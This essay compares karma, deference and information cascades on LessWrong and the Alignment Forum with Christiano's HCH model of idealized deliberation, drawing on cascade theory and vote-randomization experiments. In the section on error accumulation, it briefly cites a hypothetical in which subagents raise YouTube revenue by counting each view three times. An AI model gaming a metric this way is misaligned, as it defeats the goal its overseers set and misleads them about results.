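# Karma, deference and information cascades on alignment forums, compared with idealized deliberation

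## HCH, the forums, and what is being compared

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend. Some of the work is experimental computer science, and some is conceptual. In the conceptual work, people argue about how very capable systems would behave, which dangers matter most and what research might help, often long before anyone can run the relevant experiment. Much of that argument takes place on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where researchers post ideas and readers vote and comment on them. Over the years, other people build on some of these ideas and forget the rest.

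Ideas may survive this process because they would withstand reflection, or because they had a well-known author, lucky early votes or a good title. Telling these apart requires an account of what "withstanding reflection" means. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who posts on both sites, offered one in a thought experiment called HCH, which tries to define exactly what a person would conclude after thinking for long enough. HCH has no votes and no audience, which makes it a useful comparison for a forum. It also has problems of its own, and a forum should do better in at least one respect.

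### The two sites

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning well. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, and his writing attracted many readers who cared about both subjects. Anyone can open a LessWrong account and post on almost any topic.

The same team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 for a narrower group. The sites share a database, and everything posted on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, but LessWrong posts need approval to appear on the Alignment Forum. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), some 50 to 100 members could post there without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Everyone else could submit work to a queue and expect a decision within three days. Submissions appeared on LessWrong in the meantime, and the reaction there helped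 the administrators decide. Working professionally in alignment was not enough for membership, which would probably require several existing members to be "excited to see your work". Reputation therefore affects who can post directly on the Alignment Forum, even before anyone votes.

Karma is the weighted sum of the votes on a post or comment, and also the total a user has earned from such votes. Votes from users with more karma count for more.

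LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum describe voting differently. LessWrong encourages users to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. The AI Alignment Forum describes voting as a distributed rating of quality and calls it "peer review", in quotation marks. A referee has to say whether an argument holds up, whereas a reader may want more of something because they think it correct or because they find it funny, timely or flattering to a view they already hold, and the score adds all of these together. Karma is mostly a measure of demand, although LessWrong's guidelines ask commenters to explain rather than persuade and to give their own perspective rather than the group's, and since 2022 readers have been able to vote separately on whether they agree with a comment.

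### Considered judgment and HCH

Christiano's earlier version of the idea, in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, starts from the fact that hard questions depend on other questions. The length of a flight depends on the weather and the crew's competence, which depends on each member's competence, and so on. It would help to have the right answers to all of those questions first. The essay imagines a person who spends a few days on a question with the usual tools of reasoning, programming, experiment and conversation, and who also has an oracle. The oracle immediately answers any subsidiary question with the person's *considered judgment*, which is whatever the person would have said after going through exactly the same process with that question.

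This is circular, and some notation shows how. Write J for the oracle, a function that takes a question and returns an answer. Write R[Q, J] for the answer that the person gives to question Q after a few days with access to J. Then J reflects the person's considered judgment if

J(Q) = R[Q, J] for every question Q.

Someone who consults J and then thinks for a few days ends up agreeing with J. Philosophers call this state, in which further reflection changes nothing, reflective equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if J may pick its answers partly at random, but it does not guarantee that there is only one.

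Christiano published a shorter version in January 2016 and named it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", an acronym that contains itself. In the text he later posted to LessWrong, *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a human called Hugh has a machine that answers questions by perfectly imitating what Hugh would say if he, too, had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano offered HCH as the best precise specification he knew of a person's enlightened judgment, though an alternative text of *Humans Consulting HCH* includes the line "It's a pretty problematic model, but we don't yet have many contenders."

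Ought, a research organisation that later tried out bounded versions of HCH with real people, illustrates the mechanism in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* with a small question, 351 × 5019. Suppose Hugh cannot do this in his head but can add and can multiply by a single digit. He might proceed as follows.

- Hugh splits the sum and puts three questions to the machine: 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. Three copies of Hugh each receive one of them.
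- The copy with 300 × 5019 asks a further copy for 3 × 5019, hears 15,057, adds two zeros and returns 1,505,700. The copy with 50 × 5019 asks for 5 × 5019, hears 25,095 and returns 250,950. The copy with 1 × 5019 needs no help and returns 5,019.
- Hugh adds up the three replies and gets 1,761,669.

Nobody in this tree sees the whole calculation. The copy who works out 3 × 5019 does not know what the product is for, and Hugh never learns how his copies reached their numbers.

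In real research, the pieces are arguments. In the comments on Christiano's post, the user Vaniver described Hugh facing a mathematical conjecture that he cannot prove. Hugh sees that three lemmas would be enough, so he passes each one to a copy of himself. The copy who receives the first lemma finds it too hard and asks for three smaller ones, and the copy who receives one of those finds a proof and sends it up. When a lemma comes back disproved or undecided, the copy above has to try another route. Vaniver also pointed out that copies in different branches cannot see each other's work, so they may prove the same lemma thousands of times, a waste that no forum's users would put up with.

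Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, had asked how such a process ever stops. If Hugh responds to a question by passing it on, his copy will do the same, and no copy will ever answer it. Vaniver replied that Hugh should answer when he can and divide the question when he can't. Kennaway accepted that this ends, provided each new question is smaller than the last, but doubted that it gained anything, since Hugh would only reach faster what he would have reached unaided. He seems right about the result, but this is not really an objection to HCH as a definition of reflection, because HCH is meant to find out what Hugh would think if time were no constraint.

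Nobody knows how far that would take him. cousin_it proposed a limited case in which each person has one day and ten queries, and the tree has ten levels. This comes to about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. Christiano estimated that this would be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, if the copies had an efficient way to refer to large bodies of material, and added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus and asked what a typical day inside the tree would look like. That comment has the highest score in the thread, and nobody answered it.

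### Plain and strong HCH

In the version described so far, a copy sends down one question and gets back one answer. *Strong HCH* also lets the copies talk to each other directly and read and write a shared external memory, as Alex Zhu (2018) explains in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views. Zhu warns that the term "HCH" causes confusion because most people use it for the plain version, often called weak HCH, while Christiano had come to use it for the strong one.

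The difference shows up when a problem needs knowledge that takes a long time to build. Zhu's example is someone who knows no calculus and has to design a rocket. Copies who start from nothing and return only single answers would struggle. With a shared memory, they can write down the mathematics as they work it out, so later copies don't have to rediscover it. Zhu compares the copies to ants in a colony and admits some confusion about the details.

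A shared memory that everyone reads and adds to is much like a forum archive. It saves the copies from working out the same lemma thousands of times, but it also lets a mistake, once written down, reach every copy. In plain HCH, a mistake could travel only up its own branch. Plain HCH therefore contrasts more sharply with LessWrong, while strong HCH is a reminder that some of what a forum does is useful.

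People also use HCH, in either version, for three purposes, and they judge it by different standards accordingly:

- As a definition of enlightened judgment, HCH has to fit intuitions about what such judgment is like, for instance that it takes in many perspectives and does not shift without new information.
- As an alignment scheme, it gives engineers a target. A question-answering AI that behaved like HCH might be safe to rely on, and the open issues are whether anyone can approximate it and at what cost.
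- As a model of computation, it has little to do with Hugh. One replaces him with some fixed procedure and works out which problems the tree could solve in principle, much as one would for a Turing machine.

The comparison with forums rests on the definition of enlightened judgment, but one of the practical variants that Christiano lists also involves a crowd. In this market variant, traders predict what a human will say after the human consults the market's own predictions. Christiano doubted that the market would be as capable as its participants. Still, its traders earn money by forecasting a person's judgment after consultation, whereas an author on LessWrong earns karma from what readers want to see now. Karma is one of several possible designs for a social process, and such a process need not reward popularity.

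### What the definition leaves out, and what it takes for granted

Hugh's tree lacks many features of a comment thread. Nobody votes, and all the copies have the same standing, so there is no famous Hugh for the others to follow. Each copy writes only for whoever asked him the question, with no wider audience to impress or offend. His time may run out, but he does not have to publish before a rival does or before the topic goes stale. He also has not taken a public position, so he can change his mind without embarrassment.

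This purity is slightly overstated. If the real Hugh has spent ten years defending a thesis, every copy remembers doing so. The Arbital essay also lets the person consult a friend during those few days, and the friend presumably reads LessWrong. HCH removes the social pressure on Hugh while he deliberates, but every copy keeps the effects of earlier pressure.

Removing the voters does not remove selection for persuasiveness either. One technique in the Arbital essay is a brute-force search that considers every possible answer, compares them in pairs and keeps the best. Christiano notes that such a search may turn up something "very persuasive without being accurate". A forum has the same problem when many authors compete for votes. Hugh can run into it on his own if he looks through enough arguments and keeps the one that impresses him most.

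The hopes for HCH depend on which human it uses. Christiano limits them to a human who is "suitably prudent and wise", and the Arbital essay concedes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would be no better than the child's first reaction. Christiano replies that adults may have crossed a threshold, because an adult knows to ask how to approach a question and a four-year-old does not. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, treats HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, which human is used and how much time each copy has. Zhu argues that the choice of human matters less than it seems. If someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and each drop of 20 points makes a person a hundred times slower, then someone with an IQ of 120 would need two billion years, which HCH can supply. But Zhu gives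 no evidence for the factor of a hundred, and more years do not help a person who never has the necessary idea.

HCH also requires that questions divide into parts that a copy can handle separately, an assumption known as the factored cognition hypothesis. The assumption clearly holds for multiplication and for chess, where Hugh can ask about the position after each possible move. Zhu thinks translation is harder, because people translate by a feel for usage that they cannot explain. Zhu also reports Christiano's suggestion that at some point one just has to rely on brute statistical regularities. Research taste, the sense of which problems are worth a year of work, looks more like translation than chess. If so, HCH may be weakest on the sort of judgment that alignment researchers most often have to make.

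Finally, errors must not pile up. Suppose the copy who worked out 3 × 5019 had returned 15,047. The copy above would have added two zeros as before, and Hugh would have announced 1,760,669, which is a thousand too low, even though nobody else made a mistake. Ought points out that a wrong reply spoils the result unless the people who use it are careful, and that more calls mean more chances of failure. If each copy errs independently one time in a hundred and nobody checks, a tree of a thousand copies has about one chance in 23,000 of containing no errors. Some failures don't require an error. Zhu imagines one group of agents deciding that raising YouTube's revenue requires more views, and another group delivering them by counting each view three times.

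The natural remedy is checking, and Hugh can do a lot of it. He can redo a calculation by another route, or ask before each step whether it might introduce a mistake. The Arbital essay compares this to computing on unreliable hardware, where the process works if checks remove errors faster than they add new ones. Christiano's intuition is that careful people can meet this condition. That may well be true for arithmetic but false for philosophy, because a check in philosophy is just another argument.

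### More than one solution

cousin_it also raised a more basic problem in the comments on Christiano's post. HCH is a fixed point, and there may be many fixed points, some of them weird. There could be a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same text as their own reply. If every copy returns it, then every copy is correctly predicting what Hugh would say, and the definition is satisfied. A less lurid possibility is that all the copies are convinced of something, such as the existence of God, on the strength of a proof that none of them can communicate.

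Suppose Hugh answers some yes-or-no question by putting the same question to the machine and repeating its reply. Then R[Q, J] = J(Q) whatever J(Q) is, so both "yes" and "no" satisfy the equation. In the Arbital essay's chess example, Hugh overlooks the fact that a game can return to an earlier position. His questions can then run in a circle, and any verdict about the positions in that circle is self-consistent.

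Christiano conceded that HCH is not uniquely defined, even for a specified human, if the questions are not well-founded, meaning that some chain of subsidiary questions never ends. There is then a class of solutions, and somebody has to rule out any bad ones. He would not count on a method "magically finding the answer". His Arbital essay had already discussed a self-reproducing answer, which it called a virus. He thought the extreme case unlikely in that essay, because Hugh can answer some questions directly and would hardly reply to those with a virus. His fallback was to require well-founded questions. This removes the multiple solutions, but it also rules out asking for "the best plan" again after finding a good one, which was one of the techniques that made the scheme look powerful.

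In an infinite tree, a belief can persist solely because everybody reports it. Something similar can happen on a forum if each member accepts a claim because the others seem to.

### Copies and copying

Every copy in HCH is Hugh, which limits the value of repeated checks because they help only insofar as the checkers make different mistakes. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If five copies of Hugh answer the same question in the same words, the majority may correct for a lapse of attention, but not for a false belief, a gap in his education or a weakness for a certain kind of argument, since all five have it. This is *correlated error*, a mistake that many people share because their views have a common source. HCH is the extreme case because every view comes from the same person. Rewording the question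 may help, but Hugh generally can't find his blind spots by asking himself where they are.

A forum has an advantage here because its members trained in different fields and have different obsessions, so one of them may immediately see something that a million copies of Hugh would miss. But this only helps if that member speaks up, which depends on how members treat each other's opinions.

*Deference* means adopting a view because someone else holds it, without having checked the reasons. It is often sensible, because nobody can check everything and a newcomer who disagrees with a careful expert is usually wrong. Someone who defers can still keep track of an *independent impression*, the view they would hold on the arguments alone. That impression can take account of other people's reasons, but not the mere fact that they hold a view. The EA Forum's *independent impression* entry traces the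 idea to a comment by Rolf Nelson and a post by Hal Finney in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the group blog that LessWrong grew out of. Few people used the idea until about 2017, when several writers took it up or reinvented it. One of them, Gregory Lewis, contrasted "credence by my lights" with "credence all things considered". The usual advice is to act on the all-things-considered view and also report the independent impression, labelled as such.

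Reporting both helps prevent an *information cascade*, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so that later choices add no information. Suppose two respected researchers praise an argument. A third finds a hole in it, assumes the other two have probably considered it, and praises the argument too. A fourth then sees three endorsements that rest on only two people's judgments. Each of them may have behaved reasonably, but the hole goes unreported. Deference alone would not have caused this. If the third researcher had written "I can't see how step four works, but I'm inclined to trust the others", the fourth would have known about the possible hole.

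HCH and the forums thus fail in nearly opposite ways. In plain HCH, the branches can't copy from each other, but they all use the same mind. A forum has many different people, who can see each other's verdicts before forming their own.

| | LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Plain HCH |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Different people, whoever chooses to write | Copies of one person |
| What is passed on | Posts and comments, with authors' names and scores, open to all | One question down, one answer up |
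| What is rewarded | Whatever readers want to see more of | Nothing; a copy just answers the copy who asked |
| How long thought may last | As long as the author can spare, while readers' attention moves on | A fixed time for each copy, no limit for the whole tree |
| How independent the answers are | Varied minds, but each can see what the others have said | No contact between branches, but the same blind spots in all |

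## Experiments on information cascades and early votes

In the early 1990s, economists worked out how information cascades start and how often they go wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) set out a simple model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and Abhijit Banerjee independently published a related one the same year. In these models, everyone tries to be right and reasons correctly, with no wish to conform, yet quite often they all reach the wrong conclusion.

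One of their examples is about peer review, so it applies to a forum that compares its voting to peer review. A journal rejects a paper, and a referee at a second journal hears about it. Since no referee judges perfectly, the second referee treats the rejection as some evidence against the paper and leans towards rejecting it too. A third referee then has two rejections to consider. A good paper may become unpublishable this way, even if the later referees liked it.

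### The standard model

People decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal about which it is, and the signal is right with probability p > 1/2. They can see what everyone before them chose, but not the signals behind those choices. Anyone who thinks good and bad are equally likely decides by tossing a coin.

- The first person has nothing else to go on and follows the signal.
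- The second person can work out the first person's signal from the choice. If the second signal agrees with it, the second person makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second person tosses the coin.
- If the first two made opposite choices, these also cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first. But if both adopted, the third person should adopt as well, even with a bad signal.

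The last step needs some arithmetic. For both to adopt, the first must have had a good signal, and the second must have had either a good signal or a bad one and a lucky toss. If the thing really is good, this happens with probability p(1+p)/2. If it is bad, it happens with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2. The third person's own bad signal has probability 1−p in the first case and p in the second. Multiplying these together and cancelling the common terms gives the odds that the thing is good:

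(1+p) : (2−p)

These odds are better than even whenever p is more than 1/2. At p = 0.6 they are 16 to 14, or about 53%, which is just enough for the third person to adopt. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted with either signal, so they learn nothing from that choice and face the same calculation. So does everyone after them, and the cascade never ends.

To find how often it is a mistake, suppose the thing is good and take people in pairs. Both members of a pair wrongly reject it with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2. They split with probability p(1−p), in which case the process starts again with the next pair. Dividing the first number by the chance that a pair does not split gives the long-run probability of a wrong cascade:

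(1−p)(2−p) / [2(1−p+p²)]

At p = 0.6, the first two people both adopt 48% of the time, both reject 28% of the time and split 24% of the time. The chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.28/0.76, or about 37%. Someone who ignored everyone else would be wrong 40% of the time, so the thousandth person in the queue does barely better than the first. A majority vote among 25 people who judged independently would be wrong only about 15% of the time.

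| Chance that one signal is right | One person alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | A majority of 25 independent judges is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 15% |
| 75% | 25% | 19% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | less than one in a million |

The last column doesn't apply to HCH, because Hugh's copies share their mistakes. If all 25 have the same signal, their majority is wrong 40% of the time, slightly more often than the cascade, so HCH has to raise p to do better. If long reflection takes Hugh from 60% to 75%, his copies comfortably beat the cascade of hasty people, but they still do worse than 25 hasty people who don't look at each other's answers.

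### What breaks a cascade

A cascade rests on the signals of one or two people, however many have joined it since, so a little public evidence can overturn it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often 1,000 people end up in the correct cascade if each private signal is right 75% of the time and everyone may occasionally see an extra signal, no more accurate than a private one. The figure is 81% with no extra signals, 86% with an average of one per thousand people, and 98% with ten.

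They also describe what may be a real case, from a village in New Mexico. A new variety of hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of growers who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse. The growers could correct their mistake because they all ate the corn.

If the best-informed person chooses first, the second person copies them and a cascade starts at once. Everyone from the third person onwards would be better off if the first person were slightly *worse* informed than the rest, because the second person would then use their own signal, and later people could infer it from their choice. It may therefore be best for experts to speak last, although Bikhchandani and colleagues admit it is hard to see how such an order would arise on its own. A respected researcher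 who comments on a forum post within the first hour roughly reverses this order.

The model also depends on people seeing each other's choices but not each other's signals. If they see the signals, a run of identical choices may still start, but every dissenting signal adds to the shared evidence, and enough of them will eventually change the crowd's choice. Finely graded choices help for a similar reason. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by In Ho Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of actions rather than just yes or no. A comment such as "60% likely, mainly because of step four" reveals much more of its author's signal than an upvote does.

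A karma score gives later readers enough information for a cascade to form. In the simple model, they need to know only the number of adoptions minus the number of rejections, not the full history of who chose what.

### Urns and songs

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory in 1997. They used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark ball, the other with two dark and one light. The experimenters secretly chose an urn at random. Participants took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from, and they earned money if they were right. A single draw pointed to the correct urn two times in three. In 56 rounds, the earlier guesses favored one urn strongly enough that a later participant should have followed them even after drawing a ball that suggested the other. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds.

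This support may be weaker than it looks, because people may follow a majority without doing the reasoning in the model. Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested this in *Informational cascades in the laboratory* and found little sign of rational updating. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their participants' choices much better. Following that rule leaves the individual somewhat worse off but helps everyone who chooses later, because earlier choices remain informative. A forum whose members overrate their own opinions may therefore be less prone to cascades than a forum of ideal reasoners.

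Unlike urn experiments, experiments with songs have no right answer, but they let researchers run the same process several times from the same starting point. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The others entered one of eight "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with zero downloads, so any large difference between them had to come from chance and imitation. In one version the songs appeared in no particular order, and in another the site ranked them by downloads, which made the social influence stronger.

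Stronger influence made the hits bigger and made it harder to predict which songs would be hits. The researchers measured quality by downloads among the people who saw no counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' true popularity ranking and let 12,207 participants carry on from the false counts. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. If ideas behave like songs, a brilliant post will probably survive a bad start and a terrible one will sink, but luck will matter a good deal for the posts in between, which are the majority.

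The comparison is limited because these experiments define "quality" as what listeners choose when nobody influences them. The equivalent on LessWrong would be the score a post gets from readers who can't see each other's votes, and those readers might all like the same bad argument. Hiding the votes gives a cleaner measure of first impressions, but these can still be very different from considered judgment.

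### Randomizing the first vote

On a real website, a high score may reflect either a good comment or lucky early votes. In MIT News's *how online ratings affect your judgment*, Sinan Aral says the two are hard to tell apart by observation. For *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) therefore cast the first votes themselves, on a Reddit-like news site that they could not name. Over five months they followed 101,281 new comments. They gave 4,049 of them an upvote on arrival and 1,942 a downvote, according to a press report reposted by Observatório da Imprensa, and left the rest alone. Readers viewed the comments more than ten million times and rated them 308,515 times, UPI (2013) reported.

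The first reader to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it already had the fake upvote. Later readers did not push the score back down, and these comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average than the untouched ones. Readers tended to correct the fake downvotes, so those had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that seeing earlier ratings changes how people rate.

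Some of this came from changed opinions and some from higher turnout, since a comment with any vote drew more voters, and voters on that site mostly voted up. The subject mattered too. *Meta: social influence bias and the karma system*, a LessWrong post about the study, quotes the finding that upvotes led to herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not detectably in economics, IT, general news or "fun". The null results for economics and IT, from a general news site, are weak evidence that technical subjects on LessWrong are free of herding, and much writing about AI strategy is closer to politics than to IT.

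The site did not sort comments by popularity, so an upvote could change what readers thought of a comment without moving it up the page. Reddit does sort by popularity. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) used a program to select the newest post on Reddit every two minutes between September 2013 and January 2014. The program upvoted a third of these posts, downvoted a third and left a third alone, with a random delay of up to an hour before it voted. Four days later it recorded the scores, and the researchers subtracted their own votes. The final data included 93,019 posts, plus 96,486 comments from a parallel experiment.

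| | One fake upvote | One fake downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed news site (Muchnik and colleagues) | Final rating 25% higher | Readers corrected it |
| Posts on Reddit (Glenski and Weninger) | Final score 11% higher | Final score 5% lower |
| Comments on Reddit (Glenski and Weninger) | No significant rise in the average | Final score 37% lower |

A few very high-scoring posts dominate the Reddit averages, while half of all posts ended with a score of 2 or less. The difference in averages only became clear once Glenski and Weninger excluded the top 1% of posts, although tests that compare ranks instead of averages found an effect in the full data. The early upvote had the largest effect on posts that were already going to do well. It raised the chance of reaching 1,000 points by 8% and the chance of reaching 2,000 by 25%, but these are relative increases in very small probabilities,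 so the typical upvoted post still scored low.

Glenski and Weninger attribute the effect on posts largely to visibility. An upvote moves a post up the list, more people see it, and most people who vote on Reddit vote up. On this explanation, nobody ignores their own evidence, so the effect is not an information cascade in the economists' sense. It still does similar damage, because the final score reflects a chance early vote.

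Visibility probably also explains why readers corrected unfair downvotes on the news site but not on Reddit. Readers have to see a comment to correct its score, and on the news site they kept seeing downvoted comments. Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so one early downvote could be enough to hide a comment. LessWrong also sorts and hides comments by score, so the Reddit results are likely the better guide to it.

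The effects of early votes do not automatically transfer from one community to another. When Glenski and Weninger looked separately at 500 Reddit communities, only about 22% showed a significant effect from upvotes, and a similar share did from downvotes. Many of the others may have had too few posts for an effect to show up. Asking users doesn't settle the question either. In an earlier survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, Reddit users said that other people's votes had little influence on their own.

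### Evidence from LessWrong itself

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomizes votes on LessWrong. The closest is a small test described in *LW anchoring experiment* (gwern, 2013), which gwern ran after another user noticed that many high-scoring articles had a first comment beginning with "Upvoted". Good articles may simply attract such comments, so gwern and some other authors who agreed to take part flipped a coin whenever they published something. The result determined whether they used a second account to post "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", with a stock reason such as "not enough math". They cast no votes, although TurnTrout's later post about the site's design, *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, describes the test as if they had.

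After a month, the eight posts with a positive first comment had an average karma of 44, and the nine with a negative one had 21. Without one very popular post, the first average falls to 33. Neither difference is statistically significant on a test that makes no assumption about how karma is distributed (p = 0.11 and p = 0.20). gwern also fitted a model that gave a highly significant result, but that model assumes much less variation between posts than these scores show. With 17 posts, the experiment could only have detected a very large effect, so its results are compatible both with the 25% effect that Muchnik and colleagues found and with no effect.

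The votes on the fake comments themselves were more informative. Positive comments ended up around zero on average, while negative ones fell to about −6. LessWrong's readers evidently disliked lazy criticism more than lazy praise, which is at least consistent with the result from the news site, where people corrected unfair downvotes but let unfair upvotes stand.

Another user once offered to test this with a script that would vote at random and undo its votes five days later. One commenter threatened to support a ban. Another estimated how much data the test would need. With 100 upvoted and 100 downvoted posts, the margin of error would be roughly two to three points. With 400 of each, which was three or four months' worth of posts at the time, it would be a little over one point. On Reddit, the gap between upvoted and downvoted posts comes to about three points for a post that would otherwise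 score 20. The smaller test might have missed an effect of that size, but the larger one would probably have detected it.

In 2019, after about ten hours of trying to model cascades, two users understood the basic idea but could not say how much harm cascades do to a community or how much effort it is worth spending to prevent them. They asked on LessWrong how common cascades are in fields such as academia, what has worked against them, and how to handle beliefs that come in degrees rather than as a yes or no. They offered up to $800 in prizes, each responsible for half. One of them funded his half through a forecasting platform meant partly to help people in AI safety and policy avoid cascades.

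The replies to the main question were mostly reading lists and objections. One commenter guessed that researchers had already spent more than 2,000 person-years studying how things spread through networks, and advised people to read that work before reinventing it. The two users' model was about biomedicine, and they invited others to extend it to communities like their own. LessWrong users therefore have a good qualitative understanding of the problem but no estimate of its size.

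The most useful objection came from a commenter who cited forecasting. Researchers who average many people's forecasts often improve the result by pushing it further from 50%. If the forecasters had mostly been echoing each other, the average would already be overconfident and the push would make it worse. The commenter took this as a sign that double-counting is not usually the main problem in forecasting, and suggested that people could avoid it altogether by explaining their numbers. For instance, a forecaster might report that their own model gives 25%, the consensus is 90%, and weighting the two equally gives 57.5%. The next person can then use only the 25%.

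### Arguments, votes and research choices

A LessWrong post does something similar when its author gives reasons. In the model's terms, readers then see signals as well as choices, and anyone who finds a flaw in the argument can point it out in a comment. Voters can also change their votes after reading such a comment, whereas people in the model choose only once. High scores may even attract criticism. One user replied to TurnTrout that a highly rated post is a more tempting target because finding a serious flaw in it earns more status and karma than finding the same flaw in an obscure post.

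The weak point is the assumption that readers check. A commenter on *Meta: social influence bias and the karma system* imagined a post that seems great apart from some mathematics they can't follow. They would probably upvote it if it already had three upvotes, but not if it had three downvotes, because the maths would probably contain an error. This is almost exactly how the third person in the model reasons. The inference is quite reasonable, but the fourth vote it produces adds no information about whether the mathematics is correct.

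Conceptual claims about AI are often harder to check than mathematics. A competent reader can go through a proof line by line, but there may be no agreed way to check whether an argument about a future system's motives is sound. In the model, this puts p close to 1/2, where the chance of a wrong cascade approaches one half. Such claims also lack an equivalent of tasting the corn. If no experiment or event bears on a claim for ten years, the small public signals that normally break a cascade have to come from other arguments, which are also hard to check. Upvotes make this worse because they don't show whether a reader checked every step or only skimmed the summary.

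The cascade model probably fits how researchers choose what to work on better than it fits how they vote. A voter gains nothing by matching the majority, and votes on LessWrong are meant only to show what the voter would like to see more of. But someone choosing a research agenda to spend two years on badly wants to be right, can see what others chose before them, and cannot evaluate every alternative. If the first few capable people pick an agenda partly for accidental reasons, later arrivals may sensibly follow them. These choices are also much harder to reverse than votes.

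### Hiding early votes

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people may do better if the first few choices stay hidden until all of those choices have been made. At p = 0.6, if nine people judged independently and everyone after them followed their majority, the crowd would be wrong about 27% of the time instead of 37%. TurnTrout proposed something similar for LessWrong, which was to hide a comment's karma and agreement scores for the first hour. TurnTrout also suggested moving the scores and the author's name below the text, since readers currently see them before the first sentence.

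Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, objected that people need the scores to decide what to read. He said he reads perhaps 10% of what he scrolls past, and that a comment at +35 is much more likely to be worth reading than one at +2. Limited reading time is therefore a cause of herding and also the main argument for keeping the scores visible. Someone else suggested letting people either see the scores or vote, but not both. This would keep the votes independent, but might leave few people willing to vote.

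Another reply defended visible scores as a way to stop unfair early downvotes from influencing later votes. The commenter often gives a strong upvote to posts that have received one, and frequently withdraws it once other people have voted. Without the score, they would not know which posts needed help. Muchnik and colleagues observed the same kind of correction. Early downvotes can do real harm, since a post that falls to −5 disappears by default even from the page that lists all posts. But this correction relies on a few attentive people with powerful votes, and on their being right about which downvotes were unfair.

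Someone asked why the site did not run a randomized test of the proposal. Another person replied that such tests are a nuisance on social platforms, and that they had learned basically nothing useful from the hundreds of hours spent on them. By the end of the exchange, the person who replied was half-persuaded to hide early scores on comments, but not on posts, where an early downvote does the most damage to visibility.

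## How LessWrong weights votes and ranks posts

The harm one careless early vote can do depends on how many points it carries and how the site uses points to rank posts. On LessWrong, one reader's vote can count sixteen times as much as another's, and how many people see a post depends largely on its first few hours.

### Votes and their weights

A single click casts a normal vote. Holding the button down, or tapping twice on a phone, casts a strong one. According to a help page by jimrandomh and others, a normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote is worth anything from 1 to 16 points:

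| Voter's karma | Strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

Through most of the range, each extra point of vote strength requires roughly twice as much karma as the one before. The site's team considered an exact logarithmic scale when designing the system in 2018, but disliked the steps it produced and picked numbers that felt right. Some users wanted a much lower maximum. One high-karma user suggested a limit of about 5, saying that a large vote felt like a burden because an unusual jump in a score may reveal who voted. The team replied that this limit would leave hardly any difference in vote strength between users with 2,000 karma and users with 200,000.

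The site also automatically upvotes each author's own posts and comments. At first, this vote was strong for both. A user pointed out that most comments get few votes, so a typical comment's score depended more on who wrote it than on what anyone else thought of it. *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) records that the team then changed the automatic vote on comments to a normal one but kept the strong vote on posts. A post by someone with 25,000 karma therefore starts at 10 points, while a newcomer's post starts at 1.

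Posts from the Alignment Forum carry a second score, marked with an omega. Votes from people with Alignment Forum voting rights change both scores, while other votes change only the LessWrong score. A large gap between the two scores might show where specialists and general readers disagree, but the comparison is imperfect because specialists' votes count in both scores and each group can see how the other has voted.

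### From karma to a place on the page

LessWrong's FAQ says that the list of latest posts uses the same formula as Hacker News, a news site popular with programmers. A member of the LessWrong team writes it out in *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*:

score = karma / (age + b)^a

The exponent a sets how quickly posts sink, and b prevents a new post from having an enormous score just because its age is near zero. The team's account does not give either value. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) reports that the original formula uses a = 1.8 and b = 2 hours. That formula also subtracts one vote to cancel the submitter's own, then raises the remaining votes to the power 0.8, so that each additional vote counts for a little less. LessWrong's version, as the team states it, does neither, so an established author's ten-point start counts in full toward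 the ranking.

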